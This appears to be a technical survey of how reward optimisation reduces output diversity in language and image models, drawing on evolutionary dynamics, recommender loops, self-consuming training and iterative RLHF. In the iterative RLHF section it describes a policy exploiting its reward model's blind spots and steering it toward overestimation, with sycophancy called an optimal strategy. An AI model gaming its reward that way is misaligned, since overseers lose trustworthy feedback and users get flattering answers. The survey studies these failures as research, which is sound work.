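With fixed fitness, selection and mutation balance when

pᵢ = μqᵢ/(μ + r̄ − rᵢ).

This is the same formula as the one for the optimum under a forward KL penalty, with the mutation rate in place of β. A low-fitness type's share is roughly the rate at which mutation produces it, divided by its shortfall in fitness.

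Biologists call this state *mutation-selection balance*. Unlike the hawk-dove mixture, it doesn't make rare types any fitter, and it lowers average fitness. With μ = 0.01 and q equal to the starting policy of the four-outcome example, the average fitness of a population consisting only of A falls from 1 to 0.994 once mutation begins. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) uses an equation that separates the effects of selection and mutation, and finds that average fitness is certain to rise only if mutation rates are very low. Without mutation, the population ends up with only the fittest types present at the start, even if fitter ones are possible.

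### Recommendations and tastes

A recommender system also changes its own rewards, because what it shows people can change what they like. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) formally models each user as having an opinion that recommendations pull towards 0 or 1. Two groups that start with slightly different opinions drift apart. If the platform occasionally shows content that disagrees with the user, opinions fluctuate around intermediate values instead. The paper simulates 100 users over 30 steps, with varying amounts of such content, and presents engagement and polarisation as competing forces the designer has to balance.

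Whether variety shrinks in a model like this depends partly on whose variety we measure. An even simpler version, calculated here as an illustration, has two topics, and a user's opinion is the share of that user's choices that are topic 1. At every step the platform shows each user the topic they already prefer, and their opinion moves a tenth of the way towards it. Of 100 users, 55 start at 0.55 and 45 at 0.45.

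After 30 steps the two groups are at 0.98 and 0.02. Each user's entropy has fallen from 0.69 to 0.09 nats, but topic 1's share across the platform has risen only from 50.5% to about 55%. If the platform shows everyone the topic that is more popular overall, all 100 users end near 0.98 and variety across the platform collapses too. In this model, personalisation narrows each user's choices but preserves the differences between users.

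Other models make different assumptions about how users' tastes respond to recommendations. The literature review in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes one in which preferences drift towards the recommended items, so engagement rises while preferences become less diverse. Dean and Morgenstern, in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), contrast this kind of self-reinforcing loop with boredom. There is evidence that people tire quickly of very similar recommendations, which lowers the reward for whatever the system has shown most and favours rare content, just as doves do better in the hawk-dove game when most players are hawks. Simulations can show the consequences of either response but not which is stronger in real users, because the modeller chooses the response in advance.

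### Retraining on selected outputs

Image generators often offer a user several pictures for one prompt. The user picks a favourite and posts it online, and the picture may end up in the training data of a later model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse this loop, in which nobody runs a reinforcement learning algorithm or computes a reward. In each round the model draws K samples, a user picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the sample's implicit reward, and the next model learns the distribution of the picks exactly.

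If K is very large, each round is still a round of Hedge with a step size of 1, so t rounds give the same policy as a KL penalty with weight 1/t, as Ferbach and colleagues point out. A small K slows the process, since no outcome's probability can grow more than K-fold in a round. In the four-outcome example, one round with K = 2 lowers D from 0.2 to 0.13, while one round with unlimited K lowers it to 0.09.

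Their first results resemble Fisher's theorem. The average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that variance goes to zero. If the starting model gives the top-scoring outcomes positive probability, the policy converges to the same limit as replicator dynamics with a fixed reward. An outcome's chance of winning a comparison depends on the current policy, but the ranking by r never changes.

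Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images, kept 2,500 by simulated choices, and retrained the model on those. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. They also tried rewarding the classifier's confidence in whatever class it chose, which didn't target any particular class. The class proportions still became more and more uneven, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

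Mixing fresh real data into each round prevents full collapse, as mutation does, by resupplying the outcomes that selection removes. The next table, calculated for this report, gives the long-run policy in the four-outcome example when K is very large and the real data have the starting distribution.

| Real data in each round | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
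| none | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 1.10 |
| two thirds | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.26 |
| all | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 1.28 |

Even 10% of real data restores most of the lost entropy here, although C is only slightly worse than the best outcomes and D remains rare. When Ferbach and colleagues used two thirds real data in their CIFAR-10 test, the classes stayed roughly balanced while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

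They also prove a limit on how far the policy can move from the real data, measured by KL divergence. The proof in effect requires curated images to make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of images users choose from. The CIFAR-10 test kept 2,500 of 50,000 images, which suggests that each was chosen from a set of 20. The curated share would then have to be below 5%, but it was a third, so the test probably fell well outside this guarantee. The theorem's condition is therefore likely to be much stricter than stability requires.

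Real data protects the model less if someone manipulates the choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeats the CIFAR-10 loop with hostile selection. Real data still pulled the outputs back towards the real distribution, but a limited amount did not defend the model.

Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, show that a loop can keep a mixture without any real data if its users disagree. Each choice follows reward u with probability s and reward v otherwise. For large K, the update is

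pᵢ′ = pᵢ [s exp(uᵢ)/U + (1 − s) exp(vᵢ)/V],

where U and V are the current averages of exp(u) and exp(v).

Dividing by those averages makes the rule favour rare outcomes. Suppose A scores 3 by u and 0 by v, B scores the reverse, and s = 0.3. When A is rare, few outcomes score well by u, so U is small and A gains a lot whenever u governs the choice. Choosing between the rewards at random therefore preserves A, which settles at about 28%. A loop that used their weighted average as a fixed reward would give u the same weight but eliminate A, because A would score 0.9 and B 2.1.

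The mixture survives only if the rewards disagree enough. Falahati and colleagues prove that neither group of outcomes disappears when the "leakage", roughly how strongly each reward reinforces the outcomes that score highest on the other, is small compared with the weight on each reward. In this example, their condition guarantees survival when the gap between A and B on each reward is more than 1.2. A direct calculation puts the exact threshold at about 0.85, so A disappears when the gap is 0.5.

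They also assume that outcomes outside the two favoured groups always lose probability, which rules out a good compromise. With s = 0.5, add an outcome that scores 2.4 by both rewards. It gains probability even when rare and eventually displaces both A and B. This fits their interpretation of the limit as a weighted *Nash bargaining* solution, a standard compromise between parties with different interests. The update increases s log U + (1 − s) log V, which is higher for the compromise outcome than for any mixture of A and B. Disagreement between users can therefore preserve variety, but it can also lead to a single answer that nobody ranks first.

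### Reward models retrained on the policy's outputs

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on human comparisons and then train the policy to score well on it. Because the policy learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, many developers repeat the process, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest outputs. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that this loop can lead to *alignment collapse*. In alignment collapse, the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots and retraining then reinforces the errors, so training never reaches the policy that a far-sighted optimiser would choose.

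A change to the policy has two effects on its future score. It changes which responses the policy produces, and it changes the data on which the reward model will next train. Standard training follows only the first effect. Gauthier and colleagues show that including both is equivalent to ordinary training on an effective reward,

r̃(y) = r(y) + g · I(y).

Here I(y) is the direction in which the reward model's parameters would move if response y had slightly more weight in its training data. The vector g is the gradient of the reward with respect to those parameters, averaged over the policy's outputs. The added product, the *steering term*, is positive if training on y would raise the scores of the policy's outputs on average.

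The exact steering term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they replace it with the effect of training on y on the score of y itself. With a squared-error loss this becomes

−(r(y) − U(y)) ‖∇r(y)‖²,

where U(y) is the response's true quality and ∇r(y) is the gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters. A response that scores 8 but is worth 5 receives a deduction, and one that scores 5 but is worth 8 receives a bonus. A second version estimates the error from how the reward model's predictions changed in its latest update, and needs no access to true quality when selecting responses.

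The practical correction is easier to defend than the theory behind it. A policy that follows the exact effective reward still maximises the retrained reward model's score, which may differ from true quality. The policy could raise that score by producing data that makes the reward model rate all its outputs more highly. Gauthier and colleagues nearly concede this when they describe sycophancy as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer the reward model towards overestimation. The simplified term avoids the problem by comparing the score directly with true quality.

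In a controlled test, true quality was a single peak in a ten-dimensional space, and the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 rounds, the standard policy first moved towards the peak and then drifted away. The corrected policy reached the peak, but its correction had access to true quality. In standard training, simply widening the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, as did keeping all past training data, although enlarging the stored sample from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. The failure therefore depends heavily on a reward model that is too small or retains too little of what it learned from earlier data.

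In the language-model test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, trained for 500 rounds. In each round it wrote eight responses to one prompt and learned from the highest-scoring one, with or without the correction. Another model then compared the trained models' answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy.

| Comparison with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
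|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using true quality | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63% |
| Correction using reward-model changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 55% |

This test measured "true quality" by how likely each response was, word by word, under a frozen copy of the starting model. The stronger correction may therefore work partly by pulling the policy back towards the starting model, and there was no run with an ordinary KL penalty to check this. The second correction doesn't use these likelihoods to select responses, but its advantage is small (one-sided p = 0.03) and comes from training with a single random seed.

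Alignment collapse is a loss of quality, and it can happen without any loss of variety. In another experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, the policy was deterministic from the start, so it had no variety to lose. It still drifted into 47 irrelevant dimensions that the reward model had mistakenly learned to reward, and its true quality fell. Conversely, a policy that always gives the same excellent answer has lost all its variety without suffering alignment collapse. Gauthier and colleagues also distinguish alignment collapse, which requires a policy that exploits a reward, from *model collapse*, a passive drift in which a model loses information by training on its own outputs.

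Retraining the reward model could increase or reduce the variety of responses. If the reward model can learn from its mistakes, it lowers its scores for overrated responses that the policy now produces often. The policy then shifts to other overrated responses that the reward model has not yet been trained on, much as a population playing rock-paper-scissors shifts away from a strategy that has become common. If the reward model is too small to correct a mistake, the overrated responses keep their advantage and the policy can concentrate on them. The reported results cover true quality and win rates but not variety, so they don't show which of these happened.

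## What has been measured in language and image models

Showing that reward optimisation narrows a model requires comparing the model just before reward training with the same model just after. Few studies do this. Many compare a finished chatbot with a different model, so the training data, method and reward all differ.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison. They first trained LLaMA 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to imitate the summaries of about 120,000 Reddit posts, a stage called *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT). They then fitted a reward model to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries and used PPO to raise the SFT model's score, with a KL penalty of weight 0.05 for diverging from the original SFT model. The result is the RLHF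 model, named for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Any difference between it and the SFT model therefore comes from the reward stage.

Each model wrote 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries were much more alike in both word sequences and embeddings. A third measure, which counts how often sentences from different summaries contradict or imply one another, showed no meaningful difference. The stories mentioned in the first section showed the same pattern.

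Kirk and colleagues also compared single summaries of many different posts, because a model could write the same summary every time it sees a given post and still write a different one for each post. The RLHF model was again less varied, but by a much smaller margin.

They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which generates 16 summaries with the SFT model and keeps the one with the highest reward model score. Across posts, the selected summaries were at least as varied as ordinary SFT summaries in wording and embeddings. Selection by the reward model alone therefore can't explain the loss of variety across posts, and repeated PPO updates probably contributed. Their main comparison of variety within a post, where the loss was largest, includes only the SFT and RLHF models.

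Raising the weight of the KL penalty reduced variety within a post instead of restoring it. With a large enough weight, the best policy is almost identical to the SFT model, which was more varied. So if variety keeps falling as the weight grows, the cause must be the training process rather than the objective.

Most of the evidence comes from short summaries. Kirk and colleagues found the same trends in OPT, another family of open models, at five sizes. But they found no meaningful differences in initial tests on models that follow general instructions. They suspect that their measures don't suit longer answers, and that the comparison is confounded because RLHF models tend to write more.

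### Colours, animals and politicians

A model that stands in for survey respondents should give answers that vary in the same way people's do. *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) tests this with two tasks from psychology. In one, a model names the colour it associates with each of 199 words. In the other, it chooses which of two animals (or politicians) is more similar to a third. The researchers simulated many respondents by raising the sampling temperature or by adding a persona or unrelated text to the prompt.

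One study tested ten 7-billion-parameter models in five pairs, each with one model aligned by preference training and one without that step. Alignment lowered the colour measure by 0.495 on average. In the similarity task, it lowered the estimated probability that a simulated population holds more than one concept of a word by 0.079.

These effects are small compared with the gap between models and people. The human score on the colour measure is 15.82, so 0.495 is about 3% of it, and all the models, aligned or not, scored far below people. In the similarity task, the human figures are 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. According to the abstract, no model reaches human diversity, but according to the results section, a few non-aligned models did on this task.

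The colour measure can also fail to separate, as it should, a population of people with different fixed tastes from one where everybody draws at random from the same distribution. For each respondent, it takes the distance between their own two answers, subtracts the average distance between different respondents' answers, and drops the sign. Suppose half the respondents always choose red, half always choose blue, and the two colours are 50 units apart. The printed formula gives 17.7, and it gives the same value if every respondent instead tosses a coin between red and blue each time. A lower score for aligned models therefore shows that their answers are less spread out, but not that the simulated individuals are more alike.

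The pairs only partly isolate reward training. Three of the five aligned models used DPO, which doesn't sample from the policy during training. Within both the Mistral and Gemma pairs, the two models share a base model but had separate instruction training. Murthy and colleagues excluded the original Llama model because too many of its answers were invalid, so OpenChat and Starling are the only complete pair in which the aligned model was trained against a reward model. The study is better evidence about preference training in general than about a closed loop.

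### Default answers and answers on request

A model that nearly always recommends a meat dish by default may still give a vegan recipe when a user asks for one. The request changes the prompt, and each prompt has its own distribution over responses, so a response with negligible probability under one prompt can have a high probability under another.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, measured both. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite sides of a cultural value, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six values, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. They applied SFT to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1.

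With every method, the trained side became dominant on neutral prompts, even on topics the training questions had not covered. Under SFT, the models chose that side on nearly all test questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Their *steerability*, the ability to take the other side when told to, also declined. It fell further with more training, and with weaker KL penalties in RLHF and DPO.

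Drift from small batches of responses can't have caused the loss in the RLHF runs, because Dierking and colleagues calculated the average reward and the KL penalty exactly instead of sampling answers. They could do this because each training question had only a few permitted answers.

SFT produced the same narrowing without any reward. Each question in these experiments had one target answer, so the best policy for the SFT objective always gives that answer, as does the best policy for an average reward with a unique maximum. SFT and reward optimisation would differ if the training data contained disagreement. If 55% of annotators prefer one answer and 45% the other, SFT on their choices trains the model towards a 55–45 split. A standard reward model fitted to the same choices scores the majority's answer higher by log(0.55/0.45), or 0.20. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05 and a reference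 that favours neither answer, the best policy then gives the majority's answer 98% of the time.

The models could often still express the suppressed side when prompted. Steerability declined later in free-form answers than on multiple-choice questions. Some models that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it, though further training weakened this ability too.

In a second test, the models only had to recognise which answer expressed a given side. Recognition fell at about the same rate as steerability, and few of the failures were cases where the model understood an instruction but refused to follow it. The researchers then briefly trained Llama-3.1 models with near-zero steerability on recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions, while the default answers mostly stayed the same. This fast recovery suggests that the earlier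 training had made the other side hard to reach but had not erased it. However, the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks.

The multiple-choice figures for default answers show only which side has the higher probability, not the entropy, so a model that gave the trained side 51% on every question would count as fully collapsed.

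### Solving problems in 256 attempts

For reasoning models, most of the debate concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after RLVR. Most of the maths comparisons have no supervised stage between the base model and RLVR, so they isolate the effect of reward training well.

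With one attempt per problem, the trained models solved more problems than the base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem. With enough attempts, base models also overtook trained ones in programming and in maths problems with images.

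In a controlled run, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level questions, without a KL penalty.

| | Training problems, pass@1 / pass@256 (%) | Test problems, pass@1 / pass@256 (%) | MATH500, pass@1 / pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
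| Step 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

By step 150, pass@1 on the test problems had more than doubled, while pass@256 had barely changed. Most of the narrowing came after that. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16.4 points on the training problems but by only 3.2 on the test problems, where pass@256 fell by 4.4.

The paper's own results don't fully support its statement that base models "consistently surpass" trained ones at large k. Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with five other algorithms. On MATH500, all six trained models had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model. On the Omni-MATH test problems, three matched or slightly exceeded the base model.

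A larger claim is that all the reasoning in the trained model already exists in the base model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, one of which the base model had missed. In a test on only two problems, the trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the base model as the base model's own more typical solutions.

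On these benchmarks, the base model could usually produce a given solution in a realistic number of attempts, but that doesn't establish a general limit on what reinforcement learning can add. The number of attempts matters because a softmax model gives every possible text some probability before training starts, which makes the claim trivial if taken literally.

Later experiments suggest that how much reward training narrows a model depends on the training recipe. Mesh Learning and the extra weight that Fan and colleagues gave to rare successes, both described earlier, raised pass@k above that of other reward-trained models. These gains don't settle whether reward training can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

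### What the crossing shows

Two invented problems are enough to make the curves cross. In the table, p is the chance of solving a problem on one attempt.

| | Easy problem, p | Hard problem, p | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.02 | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 0.9 | 0.001 | 45% | 61% |

The trained model can still solve the hard problem, given enough attempts. A crossing shows that its chance of success on some problems has fallen so low that k samples often include no correct solution.

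Pass@k also doesn't measure variety among correct answers. A model that solves a problem in 30% of samples with one method has the same pass@k as a model with ten methods that each solve it in 3% of samples. Training could remove nine of those ten methods without changing pass@k, as long as the tenth rose to 30%. Pass@k can also fall on a problem that has only one workable method.

Lucky guesses matter when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would solve a problem about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without reasoning, and the base model still did better on the remaining 18. They also read the solutions to hard problems and found valid reasoning for most of them. The programming results are more convincing because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests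 by luck.

Three further tests looked for the cause of the narrowing:

- **Temperature.** The researchers raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its token entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so a uniform sharpening of token probabilities explains only part of the loss.
- **Group size.** With 32 samples per problem instead of 8, pass@128 was higher, as we would expect if small groups miss rare solutions. But that run stopped at 220 steps, before it had converged, and shorter training also preserves pass@k.
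- **KL penalty.** A penalty of weight 0.001 left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Kirk and colleagues also saw a KL penalty reduce variety, with a different task and algorithm. As explained earlier, the best policy under a KL penalty can't account for such a loss on training problems.

### Glossy pictures

Image generators trained on human preferences often drift towards one look. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) call this *preference mode collapse* in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*. The generator's pictures score well with the reward model, but they have similar faces, share a single style or are overexposed.

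The researchers blame biases in the reward model. HPS-v2.1, a popular reward model, gives high scores to smooth, glossy pictures that people like less. In one example, a generator prompted for minimalism produced an oily, over-rendered picture, which the reward model still rated highly. The score dropped when the researchers added "realistic" to the prompt. A bias like this creates a reward gap between styles that people may like equally, and training then suppresses the lower-scoring style for the same reason it suppresses C in the four-outcome example.

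The DivGenBench benchmark has 3,200 prompts in four equal groups, which ask for particular kinds of people, artistic styles, layouts, and light or colour. Each group has its own measure of how much the pictures vary. Because the prompts request different things, the benchmark tests whether a generator can still produce a style on request, much like the steerability test for language models. A generator could therefore do well even if it drew the same picture every time it received a given prompt.

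Chen and colleagues report that reward-trained generators tend to have either high preference scores or high variety, and that their method achieves both. The method first learns a correction to the reward model while the generator is frozen, then trains the generator on the corrected reward. If changing only the reward preserves variety, biased scores are a large part of the problem. However, the correction is chosen to raise the scores of the frozen generator's own pictures, so it may also work by favouring output like the original model's, as a reference policy would.

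### Other reasons for similar answers

*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) puts the blame on annotators, who tend to prefer typical text. In a simple version of the argument, an answer's reward is its true quality plus a small bonus, λ log q, where q is its probability under the reference model. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is then proportional to

q^(1 + λ/β) exp(quality/β).

Suppose A and B are equally good and the reference prefers A by 3 to 1. Without the bonus, the ratio stays at 3 to 1 for every β. With λ = 0.05, it becomes 9 to 1 at β = 0.05 and about 177,000 to 1 at β = 0.005. The annotators' small bias makes the rewards differ and optimisation magnifies the difference, so both contribute to the narrowing. The bias can't explain narrowing under RLVR, because a program that checks answers gives no extra reward for typical ones.

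Some narrowing happens before any reward training, and the one-sided SFT runs of Dierking and colleagues show how quickly supervised training can cause it. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, which follows a series of models through each stage of training, finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect diversity differently, and that effects on next-token predictions differ from effects on complete outputs. Comparing a base model with a finished chatbot measures only the combined effect of these stages. Supervised training can also widen a model's abilities. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained on a stronger model's solutions and found that its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k they tested.

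*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that separate models give similar answers to open-ended questions. Shared training data is a natural explanation. Similarity between models does not imply low entropy within each one, since two models could have identical but very broad distributions. It can still help to identify a cause of collapse. Under drift, the winning answer is random in each run, so if drift were the main cause, models would collapse onto different answers. When they agree, a shared starting preference or a shared bias in their rewards is a more likely cause.

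### Moral reasoning

If moral questions have many good answers, a method that spreads probability over them might do better than one that maximises average reward. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with detailed marking criteria. The "Public" part contains real-world dilemmas, and the "Theory" part asks for reasoning within a particular ethical framework. A small model trained to imitate GPT-5's marking supplied the reward.

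FlowRL, the diversity-seeking method, trains the model to produce each response with probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward and β here is a positive constant that sets how strongly training favours high rewards. The other methods train it to maximise average reward. The table gives the average score over eight samples.

| Method | Public, Qwen2.5-7B | Public, Llama-3.1-8B | Theory, Qwen2.5-7B | Theory, Llama-3.1-8B |
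|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| PPO | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| GRPO | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| FlowRL | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

FlowRL beat PPO and GRPO in every column of the results table but never beat DAPO. Zhang and colleagues conclude that alignment doesn't necessarily need methods that preserve diversity. To explain the result, they plotted high-scoring responses to six problems by meaning. Responses to the moral problems clustered more tightly than those to the maths problems, where quite different solutions scored equally well. A method that converges on one kind of answer loses little if nearly all the good answers are of that kind.

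This usefully corrects the assumption that open-ended questions always have widely scattered good answers, but the scores don't measure diversity. An average over eight samples has the same expected value as the score of one sample, so a model scores no higher for giving eight different good answers than for giving the same one eight times. Average reward is also what FlowRL's competitors train to maximise.

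The comparison doesn't isolate the choice of objective either. DAPO and GRPO both maximise reward, yet on the Public dilemmas with Qwen they differ more than DAPO and FlowRL do. DAPO's advantage may come from its other features, including the raised clipping limit, which helps keep entropy up.

The clustering may partly reflect the marking criteria. If answers score higher for mentioning five particular considerations, the highest-scoring answers will all mention them. Two such answers could recommend opposite actions and still lie close together in a plot of answers by meaning. Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the current way of constructing rewards.

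### Modes, entropy and support

The three effects in the general claim have different amounts of evidence behind them.

| Effect | Clearest evidence | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed modes | Dierking and colleagues: the side of a value opposed by training becomes rare by default | SFT on one-sided data has the same effect |
| Lower entropy | Yue and colleagues: at the same temperature, token entropy on one maths benchmark is 0.22 after training and about 0.47 before | token entropy doesn't count methods |
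| Lost support | Yue and colleagues: after long training, the model solves fewer problems in 256 attempts | shows only a loss of effective support |

Sampling cannot show that an outcome's probability is exactly zero. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the 95% confidence level. After 1,024 straight failures, that upper limit falls to about 0.3%.

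The sampling software can, however, reduce a token's probability to exactly zero even when the model does not. Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6, which exaggerates differences in probability, and with a "top-p" setting of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens once the others add up to 95%. Suppose the choice between two tokens determines which method a solution uses. If the model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, the temperature changes the split to 91% and 9%, and top-p keeps both. If training moves the model to 90% and 10%, the temperature changes the split to 97.5% and 2.5%, and top-p removes the second token, so a method that the model would choose one time in ten never appears in the samples.

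Both tokens would remain at temperature 0.9, which the researchers used in one of their entropy-matching tests. The trained model still did worse than the base model in that test, so these settings probably don't explain the whole loss. For short answers, researchers can avoid the problem by reading the probabilities directly from the model, as Dierking and colleagues did for multiple-choice questions.

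## Objectives that keep several outcomes, and what they cost

If one part of training causes a loss of variety, changing that part should prevent the loss. Researchers have tried changing the target distribution, the weight of common outcomes in each update, and the reward itself. Most of these changes keep more outcomes, usually by leaving some probability on outcomes that earn less than the highest reward.

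### Sampling in proportion to reward

A *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, aims to produce each outcome with probability proportional to its reward. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, explain the method before adapting it to language models. The network builds an outcome in steps, and training looks for a policy and a constant Z such that every path to every finished outcome x satisfies

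Z · P(path) = R(x) · B(path | x).

P is the policy's probability of taking the path, and R(x) is the reward. B is a second distribution, which divides each outcome's reward among the paths that lead to it. Summing the equation over all paths to x removes B, because its values sum to 1, and leaves p(x) = R(x)/Z, so the number of paths to x doesn't affect its probability. In the grid where 35 paths lead to one end point and 7 to another, if B divides the reward evenly, each path to the first end point is one fifth as likely as each path to the second, and the two end points are equally likely.

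This correction doesn't help with text, because a language model can write a given string in only one order. If one method has a thousand wordings and another has one, the wordings count as 1,001 separate outcomes, and the first method gets 99.9% of the probability.

Reward-proportional sampling also gives a lot of probability to mediocre outcomes if there are many of them. With two outcomes of reward 1 and a thousand of reward 0.1, the two good ones together get only 2% of the probability. Sampling in proportion to exp(15r), where r is the reward, raises their share to 99.9%.

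FlowRL uses an exponential of this kind, with a target proportional to q exp(βr), where q is the reference policy's probability and β is 15 in the main runs. This is the tilted reference, the optimum under a KL penalty of weight 1/β, so answers with equal reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference policy. Zhu and colleagues describe FlowRL as a shift from maximising reward to matching a distribution, but they show in an appendix that it maximises a combination of reward, entropy and likelihood under the reference.

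To train the model, FlowRL minimises the square of

log Z + log p − βr − log q,

with a small separate network to estimate log Z. To keep gradients stable, Zhu and colleagues also divide log p and log q by the length of the response. This changes the target considerably. For responses that all have L tokens, a perfect fit now means a probability proportional to q exp(Lβr). At 1,000 tokens that is like lowering the KL penalty weight from 1/15 to 1/15,000.

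On six maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 35.6% accuracy with FlowRL and 32.5% with GRPO, while Qwen2.5-32B averaged 48.4% with FlowRL and 38.3% with GRPO. But on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the smaller model did worse with FlowRL, scoring 54.5% compared with 64.5% with GRPO. The gains may come as much from implementation as from the objective. When Zhu and colleagues removed FlowRL's reweighting of samples from older versions of the policy, the smaller model's average fell to 26.7%, below the 32.5% it reached with GRPO.

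GPT-4o-mini rated the variety within sets of 16 solutions to AIME problems on a scale from 1 to 5. FlowRL's score was nearly double that of PPO, the next best method. But FlowRL's accuracy on these problems was below 25%, so most of the rated solutions were wrong, and the score doesn't measure how many correct methods the model could produce.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

Under the exact softmax gradient, B disappears from the four-outcome example because each logit's rate of change contains the outcome's own probability. Sinha and colleagues cancel this factor with *inverse probability scaling* (IPS), which replaces each reward rᵢ by wᵢ = rᵢ/pᵢ. The gradient treats wᵢ as a fixed number, so the logits change at the rate

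dzᵢ/dt = pᵢ(wᵢ − Σ pₖwₖ) = rᵢ − pᵢS, where S = Σ rₖ.

Each logit stops changing when pᵢ = rᵢ/S. Sinha and colleagues prove that the policy converges to this distribution from any starting logits if the rewards are non-negative and not all zero.

In the four-outcome example S is 2.9, and the policy ends at about 0.34 for A, 0.34 for B, 0.31 for C and 0 for D. A started three times as likely as B, but they become equal because the log-odds of A against B change at the rate −(p_A − p_B)S, which always shrinks the gap between them. The extra variety lowers the average reward by 0.03, to 0.97. Because D has a reward of exactly zero, the policy still converges to a proper face, the triangle ABC.

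It matters that the gradient treats wᵢ as fixed. Otherwise the scaled objective, the average of rᵢ/pᵢ, would equal S for every policy with full support and give training no direction. With wᵢ fixed, the update is ordinary gradient ascent on

Σ rᵢ log pᵢ.

IPS still maximises a single number, but that number is no longer linear in the policy, and it falls without limit as the probability of any rewarded outcome goes to zero. Maximising it is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence from the distribution rᵢ/S to the policy.

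Adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy under this objective, but not under average reward. If we add 1 to every reward in the example, the best policy gives D a probability of 14%, even though D is still by far the worst outcome.

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to the average-reward objective and present IPS as a correction. But IPS changes both the objective and the update rule, so its success doesn't establish whether the original objective or the original update rule caused the collapse. The replicator equation also removes the factor pᵢ and keeps B, but it still maximises plain average reward. An experiment that included a replicator-style update would distinguish the two explanations.

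### Tests on grids and hypotheses

In practice the policy's exact probabilities are unknown, so IPS-GRPO estimates them from each group of samples. Suppose a group of eight contains seven As and one B, all with reward 1. Plain GRPO makes no change, because all the rewards are equal. IPS-GRPO divides each reward by the outcome's share of the group, 7/8 for A and 1/8 for B, which gives each A a scaled reward of 1.14 and B a scaled reward of 8. The mean is 2, so the update favours B over A.

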